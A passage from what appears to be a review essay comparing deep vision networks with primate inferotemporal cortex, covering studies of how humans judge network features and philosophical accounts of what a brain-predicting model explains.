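Lappe and colleagues applied a similar idea to neurons that prefer bodies. They recorded from two body patches in macaques viewing 475 images of a computer-generated monkey in different poses. They then fitted weights to predict each recording channel's responses from the features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading image changes. Although they fitted the weights using only body images, the predictions for objects correlated significantly with the real responses in about 94 per cent of channels in one patch and 95 per cent in the other.

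To find out why an object excites a body cell, they searched for the body image most similar to it according to the model, then looked for the network features responsible. A feature's importance is proportional to the product of its activity for the object, its activity for the body, and the square of its weight for that neuron. With a weight of 1, a feature with activities of 3 and 2 would count as 6, while one with activities of 5 and 0 would count as 0 because the body lacks it. Tracing the important features back to the pixels highlights the matching parts of both images.

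For many channels, the highlighted part of the object looked like a limb, tail, head or torso. Other features were diffuse and harder to interpret, and some objects that drove a neuron strongly had no clear counterpart among the bodies. The published examples come from channels that the model predicted well. The researchers had not yet shown the animals the highlighted parts alone, which would test whether those parts drive the neurons.

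### The part of the response that people can name

Some of what IT represents corresponds to ordinary words. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, asked people to describe 96 photographs of objects. From the answers they built one model of visible features, such as "eye", "tail" and "circular", and another of categories, such as "mammal" and "animal". Both models explained a significant part of the similarity structure in human IT, measured by fMRI in four people, and neither did significantly better.

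Combining the words for parts with the words for categories added nothing significant. Things with eyes and tails are usually animals, so the two sets of words lead to largely the same predictions. A researcher can therefore describe the IT response in words without knowing whether the region encodes the parts, the category or both.

In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components of human ventral-stream*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) compared such words with networks. They used MEG recordings from 15 people looking at 92 photographs, and estimated which visual area each signal came from. The networks were CORnet-Z, which passes signals only forwards, and CORnet-R, which also has recurrent connections within each area. The nameable model had 229 labels, again supplied by people.

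Between 66 and 128 milliseconds after the image appeared, the networks explained the response in V1 to V3 better than the labels did. In a higher region that included IT, the labels did better for much of the time between 146 and 488 milliseconds. There, the labels explained all the variance that the networks did, and some that they did not. Labels for object parts, such as "wheel", and basic categories, such as "face", accounted for this advantage.

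People can name part of IT's late response, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to describe IT in words. But the networks fail to capture that part, so the names have no counterpart in the networks and are little help in describing them.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Jozwik and colleagues gave each of the 229 labels its own weight, but they weighted the networks only by whole layers, 26 in all (counting CORnet-R's layers separately at each time step). Storrs and colleagues had found that reweighting the features within layers greatly improves a network's match with IT, so the networks might contain the nameable information but in the wrong proportions. The labels also came from people who had already recognised the objects. They describe what IT represents but don't explain how the brain finds an eye or a wheel in an image.

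### Explaining IT with the network it is meant to explain

Suppose a researcher finds that a unit in some network closely matches an IT neuron, and looks up what the neuron encodes. If the answer is "a position along an axis in AlexNet's sixth layer", the researcher has learned only that the unit behaves like a weighted sum of AlexNet's units. To understand the unit in human terms, the researcher would have to interpret AlexNet, which is the kind of task that IT was supposed to help with.

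Whether an account of IT leads into this circle depends on where its terms come from:

| Account of IT | Where its terms come from | Circular if used to explain a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand cells | The experimenters' judgment | No |
| Face axes (2017) | Landmarks and pixels | No |
| Nameable parts and categories | Descriptions by people | No |
| Object map | AlexNet | Yes |
| Switching face code | Mainly AlexNet | Yes |
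| Body-like parts of objects | ResNet-50 | Yes |

Some descriptions of IT are themselves defined using deep networks. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* uses the first two principal components of AlexNet's sixth layer to define the object space that IT is thought to encode.

In other cases an ordinary word hides the dependence on a network. In *A Convolutional Neural Network Interpretable Framework for Human Ventral Visual Pathway Representation*, Xue, Wu and colleagues labeled voxels in the human brain using Network Dissection, which labels units by their overlap with marked concepts. An fMRI voxel doesn't produce an image map to compare with the concepts, so they built one for each voxel by adding up a network's feature maps with the weights that best predicted the voxel. If the method labels a voxel "person", the label strictly describes that mixture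 of network channels.

Network-based accounts can still teach people about the cortex. Bao and colleagues' map had a quadrant for stubby inanimate objects that matched no known region, so they looked for one and found it. In Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao calls this the first time, as far as he knows, that a deep network correctly predicted a previously unknown feature of the brain. But here the network helped to explain IT, not the reverse.

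Ordinary words like "stubby" and "animate" may make part of AlexNet easier to understand, but people can find those words without recording from a monkey, by looking at which images lie at each end of AlexNet's main directions. The recordings show that IT is organised along similar lines.

The 2017 face code is the best candidate for explaining a network without circularity, because it is accurate and does not depend on any network. But it applies only to faces, and the one network that Chang and Tsao tried, a five-layer network trained to identify people, explained only 30 per cent of the variance in the face cells' responses, about half as much as the axis model. This figure may understate the match, because they used only 52 of the network's 500 output units, since including more led to overfitting. The β-VAE matched single face cells more closely, but people had named its units without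 using the neurons.

### Control without a description

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed how much researchers can do with neurons they cannot describe. They recorded from sites in macaque V4 and fitted a network's units to predict the sites' responses to ordinary images. They then adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a site's predicted firing rate and showed the resulting image to the monkey.

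At most of the sites, the new images produced stronger responses than any of the natural images had, by roughly 40 per cent on average. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping the others quiet, and often came close, even when the sites' receptive fields overlapped. Many of the images look like abstract textures to human viewers and don't suggest a name for what the neurons encode.

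There is a good case for calling this understanding. The images were unlike those used to fit the model, and they pushed the neurons into states that ordinary images had not produced, so a model that only summarised the earlier recordings should have failed. The less robust network in Prince and colleagues' IT experiment showed that such success isn't guaranteed. A V4 neuron may also have no short description in any human language. If so, requiring one would make understanding depend on vocabulary, even though the researchers can already predict the neuron's response and say how to change it.

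Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo describe this knowledge as embedded in the network. It consists of millions of weights that no one has translated into anything simpler, so the researchers could use it only by running the model. This knowledge is enough to control V4, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the network itself, because that person already has the weights.

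## Are the features of brain-like networks easier for people to understand?

No published study appears to have measured both how closely networks match inferior temporal (IT) cortex and how well people understand their features. Indirect evidence from related experiments is mixed. Networks that make more human-like decisions are no easier to understand. But networks that share more features with other networks predict IT better, and people find the shared features easier to interpret. Training one network on human judgments of similarity also made its features easier to locate, although the network became less accurate.

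All these experiments test legibility, not whether people know how the network uses a feature.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a forced-choice task to measure how easily people can understand individual units in a network. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it as little as possible. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, excites the unit, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

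The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. About thirty people judged each unit.

When the examples were natural photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and most differences between networks were not significant. No network's features were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Features were no easier to understand in networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, or in networks whose decisions were more like people's. The result for human-like decisions is evidence against a simple link between resembling people and being easy to understand, but it concerns similarity in behaviour rather than similarity to inferior temporal (IT)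 cortex.

The figure of 80 per cent also overstates how easy the networks are to understand, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, performance dropped sharply. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea how it responds to others.

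In another condition, the researchers replaced the natural examples with images generated to excite the unit. These images helped participants less than the natural examples did in every network, but they helped significantly more for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version. Prince and colleagues had found a similar contrast in IT, where images designed with a robust ResNet-50 controlled the neurons more precisely. These results suggest that a closer match to IT makes generated images easier to understand, but a single pair of networks isn't enough to establish it.

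### Passing the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the forced-choice task. If several of the images that don't excite a unit show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what excites the unit.

To see how much this helps, Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine networks, replacing the exciting images with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images provide almost no information about what excites the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

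The original ranking reverses when each network is measured from its own baseline. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own.

Subtraction is not the only possible correction. Suppose participants always choose correctly when they understand a unit, and score at the baseline when they don't. The share of trials on which they understood the unit is then

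(83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32

which is practically a tie. With either correction, the original lead disappears. The broad finding that the nine networks differ little may survive, but the forced choice cannot support fine comparisons between them.

### Scores that need no participants

Testing every unit in a network on people would be extremely expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the judgment of how interpretable each unit is. The index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* is the average similarity among the five images that most excite a unit. To validate the index, David Klindt and colleagues used its similarity measure to make the same forced choices that people had made. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the measure predicted people's choices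 with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then applied the method to macaque IT, using responses from 449 recording sites to 1,379 images. Directions that combined many sites were easier to interpret than single sites. Some of these directions responded to faces, keyboard keys or round objects. Combinations were also easier to interpret than single neurons in the set of 159 face neurons that Higgins and colleagues had matched to nameable units.

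A network whose units copied IT neurons exactly might therefore still have units that are hard to understand. But people did not judge the images that excited these neurons, and the index works less well for the complex features of later layers. Networks with random weights also had combinations of units that were easier to understand than single units, so the advantage of combinations does not have to come from anything the brain has learned.

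*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) suggests that single neurons in earlier visual areas may be easier to understand. For most of the macaque V1 and V4 neurons it examined, verbal descriptions of what drives extreme responses were enough to generate new images that were also predicted to produce extreme responses. The evidence doesn't cover IT.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the whole forced choice. Let *E*⁺ be the images that excite a unit and *E*⁻ the images that don't, and let *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ be the two new photographs. A program calculates the average similarity *s* between each new photograph and each set. Its probability of choosing correctly is

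*p* = σ(α[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of photographs.

These scores agree well with people's. The correlation was 0.98 across the networks and conditions tested in 2023, and 0.80 across individual units, which is close to the limit set by noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to pick the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest to understand. When 236 people then took the test, their results matched the predictions.

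However, the formula allows the program to answer by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found people doing. Suppose both new photographs have a similarity of 0.3 to the exciting images, while *q*⁻ has a similarity of 0.7 to the unexciting images and *q*⁺ has only 0.2. The expression in square brackets is then (0.3 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.5, so the program will favour the right answer even though it has no information about what excites the unit.

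The automated score made it possible to compare over 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to be less legible, with a correlation of about −0.5. Legibility also declined within one ResNet-50 as its accuracy improved during training, after rising to about 0.93 in the first pass through the training images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

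Linsley and colleagues found that the match to IT also declines among the most accurate networks. This is consistent with the idea that brain-like networks are more legible, but if legibility and IT match both fall as accuracy rises, they will tend to correlate even when neither affects the other. Any direct test therefore has to take accuracy into account.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

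In the main part of their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that gave participants no wrong answer to rule out. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

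The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from each network's final representation. They chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of ImageNet categories, and for each photograph took the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Selecting features this way improves on choosing units at random because it concentrates on features that affect the network's classifications.

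For each feature, participants saw a generated image and nine photographs that excite it, with heatmaps showing where in the photographs it is active. To measure localizability, one group then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. To measure what the researchers call semanticity, another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. About 440 people took part, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

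Scoring a click takes some care, because some features are active in one small spot and others across most of the photograph. Let *p* be the fraction of the heatmap with values no higher than the clicked point, and let *m* be the same fraction for a point of average activity. The score is

0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is less than *m*

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

so a click on a point of average activity always scores 0.5. If a feature is active in a small spot and 80 per cent of the photograph is below average, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or 0.875.

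The researchers scored the descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, computed by a version of CLIP, between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Chance level is 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The table combines the legibility scores with accuracy and human alignment figures from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a conference abstract on the clicking task. The last two columns show how often each network agrees with people about which images are similar.

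| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-grained similarity (%) | Coarse similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
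| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

ViT-B was more legible than all four foundation models, which are about its size. This may be because the researchers selected features by their importance for ImageNet categories, which may favour networks trained on category labels.

Participants' confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which ranked last on localizability and agreement. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they don't, so testing their predictions gives stronger evidence than asking them whether a feature seems meaningful.

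### Which properties went with legibility

Colin and colleagues compared the three legibility scores with nine measured properties of the six networks, and reported these correlations:

| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS images) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels images) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
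| Fine-grained similarity (NIGHTS images) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine-grained similarity (Levels images) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Locality is how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. The researchers measured it with a formula that compares the sum of the heatmap's values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

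*H* = (√*n* − sum / root of summed squares) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels. With four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give *H* = 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1. A local feature might respond to a dog's ear, whereas a diffuse one might respond to parts of the dog, the grass and the sky, leaving people unsure what those parts have in common.

The clicking task's scoring works against local features. Random clicking would average 0.5 on a diffuse feature with half the photograph below average, but only 0.35 on a local one with 80 per cent below average. Local features also tended to have better descriptions, which involve no clicking.

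How easily people understood features correlated with coarse similarity, which concerns broad kinds of thing (such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass), but not with fine-grained similarity, which concerns small visual differences (such as those between two species of butterfly). People may find a feature easier to understand if it groups things into the categories they use themselves.

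With only six networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The table contains 27 correlations, so one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance. Six were significant, all of them for locality or for coarse similarity on the THINGS images. A strict correction for the number of tests would leave only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility. That correction is somewhat harsh because the three legibility scores largely agree with one another, but their agreement also means that the six significant results amount to only about two separate findings.

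The result for coarse similarity is also less certain than it looks. Colin and colleagues describe their figures as rank correlations, but the 0.84 for localizability is close to the ordinary correlation between the published scores. The rank correlation calculated from those scores is 0.77, and with only six networks, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

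Six networks are also too few to show that accuracy is unrelated to how easily people understand a network's features, as Colin and colleagues suggest it is. Their correlation of −0.48 for ImageNet accuracy is not significant, but it is about the same as the one Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

The evidence on locality conflicts too. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activity was and how easily people could understand the unit. They compared single units, many from earlier layers, whereas the 2026 study compared whole networks using features from sparse autoencoders. Locality might predict which networks are easier to understand but not which units are, or the forced-choice task might have hidden its effect.

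Human alignment in this study means agreement with people's judgments. It included no neural recordings and no measure of how well the networks match IT. Coarse similarity might be connected to IT, since broad categories account for much of the similarity structure in human IT. If so, networks that match IT on these categories might also be easier to understand, but the correlations in the table don't test this hypothesis.

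### Training networks on human judgments

Comparing a network's legibility before and after changing it gives better evidence of cause than comparing networks that differ in many ways. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgments of fine-grained similarity. It also included DINOv3.

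| Network | Agreement with human judgments (%) | Localizability (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 |

The analysis covered 119 participants. The fine-tuned network was significantly more legible than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Its features were also more local and, in the researchers' view, less visually rich.

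This seems to contradict the larger study, in which fine-grained similarity did not correlate with legibility. But that study's six networks scored within a narrow range on this measure, from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2 well above that range. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made the features more legible by making them more local.

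The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also lacked a control network fine-tuned for the same length of time on scrambled judgments, which would have shown whether the content of the human judgments mattered. Less accurate networks tend to be more legible, so the drop of seven percentage points in accuracy might explain some of the gain in legibility.

Researchers have aligned networks with people in other ways without testing whether this makes the networks easier to understand. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes several of these methods. In one, which Thomas Fel and colleagues call harmonisation, a network learns both to classify photographs and to rely on the parts that people consider important. It can do this without becoming less accurate.

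Linsley and colleagues found that harmonisation, which trains networks to use the image regions people use, improved the networks' predictions of IT. Yet in the comparison of six transformers, networks that used the same regions as people were hardly easier to understand, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.30. These results suggest that a network could match IT better without becoming easier to understand. A participant may know that a network is using a dog's head but not which property of the head excites a feature.

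### Training networks on brain recordings

Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues directly changed how closely networks matched IT by training them to represent images more as macaque IT does. The networks' behaviour became more like people's, and small, deliberately misleading changes to images fooled them less often. The researchers did not test whether people could understand the networks' features, though their experiment could have included such a test.

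A much smaller project did combine brain data with a legibility score. In *Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment*, Pogoncheff (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to sort small photographs into ten categories, then fine-tuned a copy to predict fMRI responses in human V4 while also training it to match the original network's outputs, so that it could still classify the photographs.

Pogoncheff scored both networks with a version of the index by Klindt and colleagues, in which lower scores mean that units are easier to understand. The average score fell from 0.354 to 0.322, or about 0.7 of the standard deviation across units. Accuracy fell from 93 to 87 per cent.

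The result is in the direction the brain-likeness hypothesis predicts, but it is weak evidence. Pogoncheff applied the index to the network's last block of layers, although the index had matched human judgments well only in early layers. No participants looked at the images. Pogoncheff tested only one network and did not fine-tune a copy on other data, such as scrambled brain responses, for comparison. Accuracy fell by six percentage points, so the network may simply have replaced complex features with simpler ones. The recordings also came from V4, not IT. *Can Neural Encoding Strategies in Humans be Useful for AI Alignment?* (2024), a web page about the project, describes it as four weeks' work for a course on AI alignment, and Pogoncheff calls it a first step.

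### Features that many networks share

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used 162 networks, 22,248 photographs of objects, and recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques.

The researchers measured how similarly each network responded to every pair of photographs. For each network, they looked for 50 dimensions that could reproduce these similarities. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more. If one dimension is high for animals and another is high for red things, two photographs of red animals will be similar because they are high on both. The researchers then matched each network's dimensions with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is the average strength of its matches, corrected for chance.

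For each of 1,059 dimensions, people looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values and said whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The photographs shared neither for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Most dimensions in the most universal group reflected a concept, alone or together with a visual appearance.

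Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted IT significantly better than the other half. Universality was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.04), so accuracy is unlikely to explain this result, although it might explain a link between IT match and the automated legibility scores.

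Mahner and colleagues conclude that the dimensions that many networks share are both interpretable and similar to the brain. This is the best available evidence for a link between interpretability and IT match, but it is indirect. They did not report whether interpretable dimensions predict IT better than uninterpretable ones shared by as many networks, and they did not correlate networks' interpretability with their IT match.

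Two properties that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose that, across networks, universality correlates with IT match at 0.74 and with legibility at 0.6. The correlation between IT match and legibility must then lie within the range

0.74 × 0.6 ± √[(1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.6²)]

which runs from −0.09 to 0.98. A strong link would be possible, but so would none at all.

This measure of legibility is also less demanding than clicking on a new photograph, because participants only had to see something in common among 64 photographs. People can be confident about features they don't understand, as happened with DINOv2. The dimensions also come from a network's pattern of similarities, and the network may not compute with them. Mahner and colleagues note that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

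Even if the link is real, much of each network remains hard to understand. Dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as universal dimensions did. People find these network-specific dimensions the hardest to interpret, and knowing about IT would help least with them.

Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks that had received further training on human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, as did the accuracy of predictions of IT and human behaviour. Similar training made DINOv2 more legible, so training on human judgments might improve both legibility and the match to IT, but no one has yet shown both improvements in the same network.

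### How to test the link directly

Some of the necessary data already exist. Zimmermann and colleagues have automated legibility scores for 835 public networks, and Mahner and colleagues have IT predictions for 162. Researchers could correlate the two sets of scores for the networks that appear in both collections, holding accuracy, layer depth and layer width constant. Six networks would not be enough, because detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent probability takes about 29 networks, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85.

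*Only Brains Align with Brains* points out that very different networks often score equally on the standard measures of IT match, so the test would also need a measure that distinguishes them.

Comparing units within one network would avoid many differences between networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues released human legibility scores for 767 units. Researchers could show the networks containing those units the images from a macaque experiment, then calculate each unit's reverse predictivity. If resemblance to IT makes units legible, the units that IT predicts well should have higher human scores than other units in the same layer. The forced-choice task measures legibility imperfectly, so a stronger version of this test would collect new judgments with the clicking and description tasks.

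To find out whether a closer match to IT makes a network's features easier to understand, researchers would have to change the match. They could train many copies of one network on both photographs and macaque IT recordings, varying how much the recordings influence each copy. As controls, other copies would train with recordings from V1, or with the same IT recordings but with the responses assigned to the wrong images. The researchers would check each copy's IT match on new images and new animals, and select copies with equal accuracy. Participants who didn't know how the copies differed would then locate and describe the selected copies' features.

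If legibility rose with IT match only in the copies trained on correctly assigned IT recordings, that would be good evidence that the rise was due to IT. An equal rise with scrambled recordings would suggest that the extra training caused it, and an equal rise with V1 recordings would mean the effect is not specific to IT. Measuring locality and coarse similarity in every copy would help show what had changed. If these properties fully accounted for the gain, engineers could train for them directly, without recording from a monkey.

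## Does predicting a brain area explain the network that predicts it?

A network's success at predicting activity in inferotemporal (IT) cortex does not show how the network works, though the network may help to explain IT. Researchers disagree about how much such networks explain about the brain, but even the networks' leading defenders do not expect a readable account of the computations inside them. Anyone who wants such an account has to experiment on the network.

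### When a network counts as an explanation of the brain

In a pair of papers titled *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that some networks do explain the ventral pathway. They start from a rule that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. Under this rule, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to the parts and activities of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

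Cao and Yamins add two requirements. First, the model has to run. It must take in new photographs and produce the behaviour in question, such as naming an object. A diagram with one box for each visual area doesn't meet this requirement because it can't process a photograph.

Second, the model has to map onto a brain the same way one animal's brain maps onto another's. Thobani and colleagues later applied this standard. For IT, Cao and Yamins provisionally take the mapping between animals to be a weighted sum, so they accept a weighted sum of a network's units as the counterpart of a monkey's neuron.

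These requirements exclude some very accurate models. For example, researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network predicted the output well, but its seven layers do not correspond to seven parts of the cell. A convolutional network trained to recognise objects comes closer to meeting the requirements, because it has roughly as many layers as the ventral pathway has areas, and its early, middle and late layers predict responses in V1, V4 and IT, respectively.

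Cao and Yamins conclude that a network that predicts a brain area can be a mechanistic model at the level of firing rates, though an imperfect one. On this view, many biological differences between the network and the brain do not matter if they do not affect the behaviour. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* lists several differences, including one it calls biologically implausible, that convolutional networks copy the same weights to every position in an image.

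Cao and Yamins acknowledge that weighted sums are probably too permissive a mapping between network and brain. A weighted mixture of V1's edge detectors need not contain any edge detectors, and a mixture of IT neurons can have a different proportion of face cells from IT itself. Cao and Yamins also require the mapping to work equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar later found that IT neurons could not predict many of the units in networks that predicted IT well, so current networks may not meet this requirement.

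Even a network that met every requirement could remain hard to understand. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Cao and Yamins doubt that a system like the ventral pathway has a short, intuitive algorithm. They expect its parts to produce the behaviour without following steps that people would find natural to describe.

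### Explaining a system by what it has to do

In the second paper, Cao and Yamins propose another route to understanding, which is to ask why a system has the form it has. They illustrate it with three models of V1:

- A short formula describes V1 neurons as filters for edges at different angles and scales. Anyone who knows the formula can work out what would happen if the filters for one angle were missing.
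- Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible, and similar filters emerged. Their model has no simple formula, but it suggests a reason for the filters.
- An early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts V1 better than either of the other models. This suggests that V1 neurons are partly the way they are because later areas need to recognise objects.

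The third model gives the most accurate predictions, but it is also the hardest to take in.

This type of explanation works only if there are few ways to solve the task. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first can also solve the second. No more systems can therefore solve the harder task than the easier one, which they call the contravariance principle. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories. So a network and a brain that both solve the harder problem are more likely to resemble each other.

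Harder tasks have fewer solutions by definition, but those solutions need not be alike. Suppose ten designs can solve an easy task and only two of them can solve a hard one. Those two may still differ, with one relying on outlines and the other on textures. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and they treat how strongly a task constrains its solutions as something to test. Very different networks match IT about equally well, which suggests that object recognition can be solved in quite different ways.

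A "why" explanation of an artificial network doesn't require a brain, because engineers chose the task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this kind of explanation may be the best understanding available. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines, which specify the architecture, the training objective and the rule for changing the weights. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

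Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some skills cannot be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

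Knowing how a network was trained leaves out much of what people want to know about it. Dujmović and colleagues, for example, trained networks that learned little except the position of one added pixel. Someone who knew the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but not about the pixel, would have expected ordinary object recognition. Lillicrap and Kording count the training data among the things nobody can summarise, so we can't expect their kind of understanding to reveal such a shortcut.

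They do not rule out a better description, and they suggest that a good one would let people write a working network without training it. Researchers have since described some smaller computations. In 2023, Kevin Wang and others found a group of interacting components that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. People may therefore be able to describe parts of a network even if the whole has no short description.

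### What good predictions are evidence of

In 2018 the neuroscientist Kendrick Kay distinguished between having a model that predicts the brain and understanding that model. Kay considered deep networks promising, but thought researchers still had to establish what type of explanation they offer, which effects they explain and how they work. Chirimuuta goes further in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, arguing that there is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. The three models of V1 fit that pattern. Chirimuuta also argues that a model can give scientists understanding without being strictly true.

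Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that good predictions don't imply a shared mechanism. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but studying the digital clock's circuits wouldn't teach anyone about the mechanical clock's gears.

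They mainly object to the experiments behind the scores. Like Dujmović and colleagues, they complain that nobody varied the properties of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's photographs separately to see which properties produced the match. Brain-Score's main IT recordings do come from images that vary systematically in position, size and pose, but the platform averages over all of them. It also averages over behavioural experiments designed to compare photographs with line drawings.

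Averaging scores across image types can hide the most informative result. Suppose one network matches people's responses with a score of 0.9 for photographs and 0.3 for line drawings, and another scores 0.6 for both. Both average 0.6, but only the first scores much lower when colour and texture are removed.

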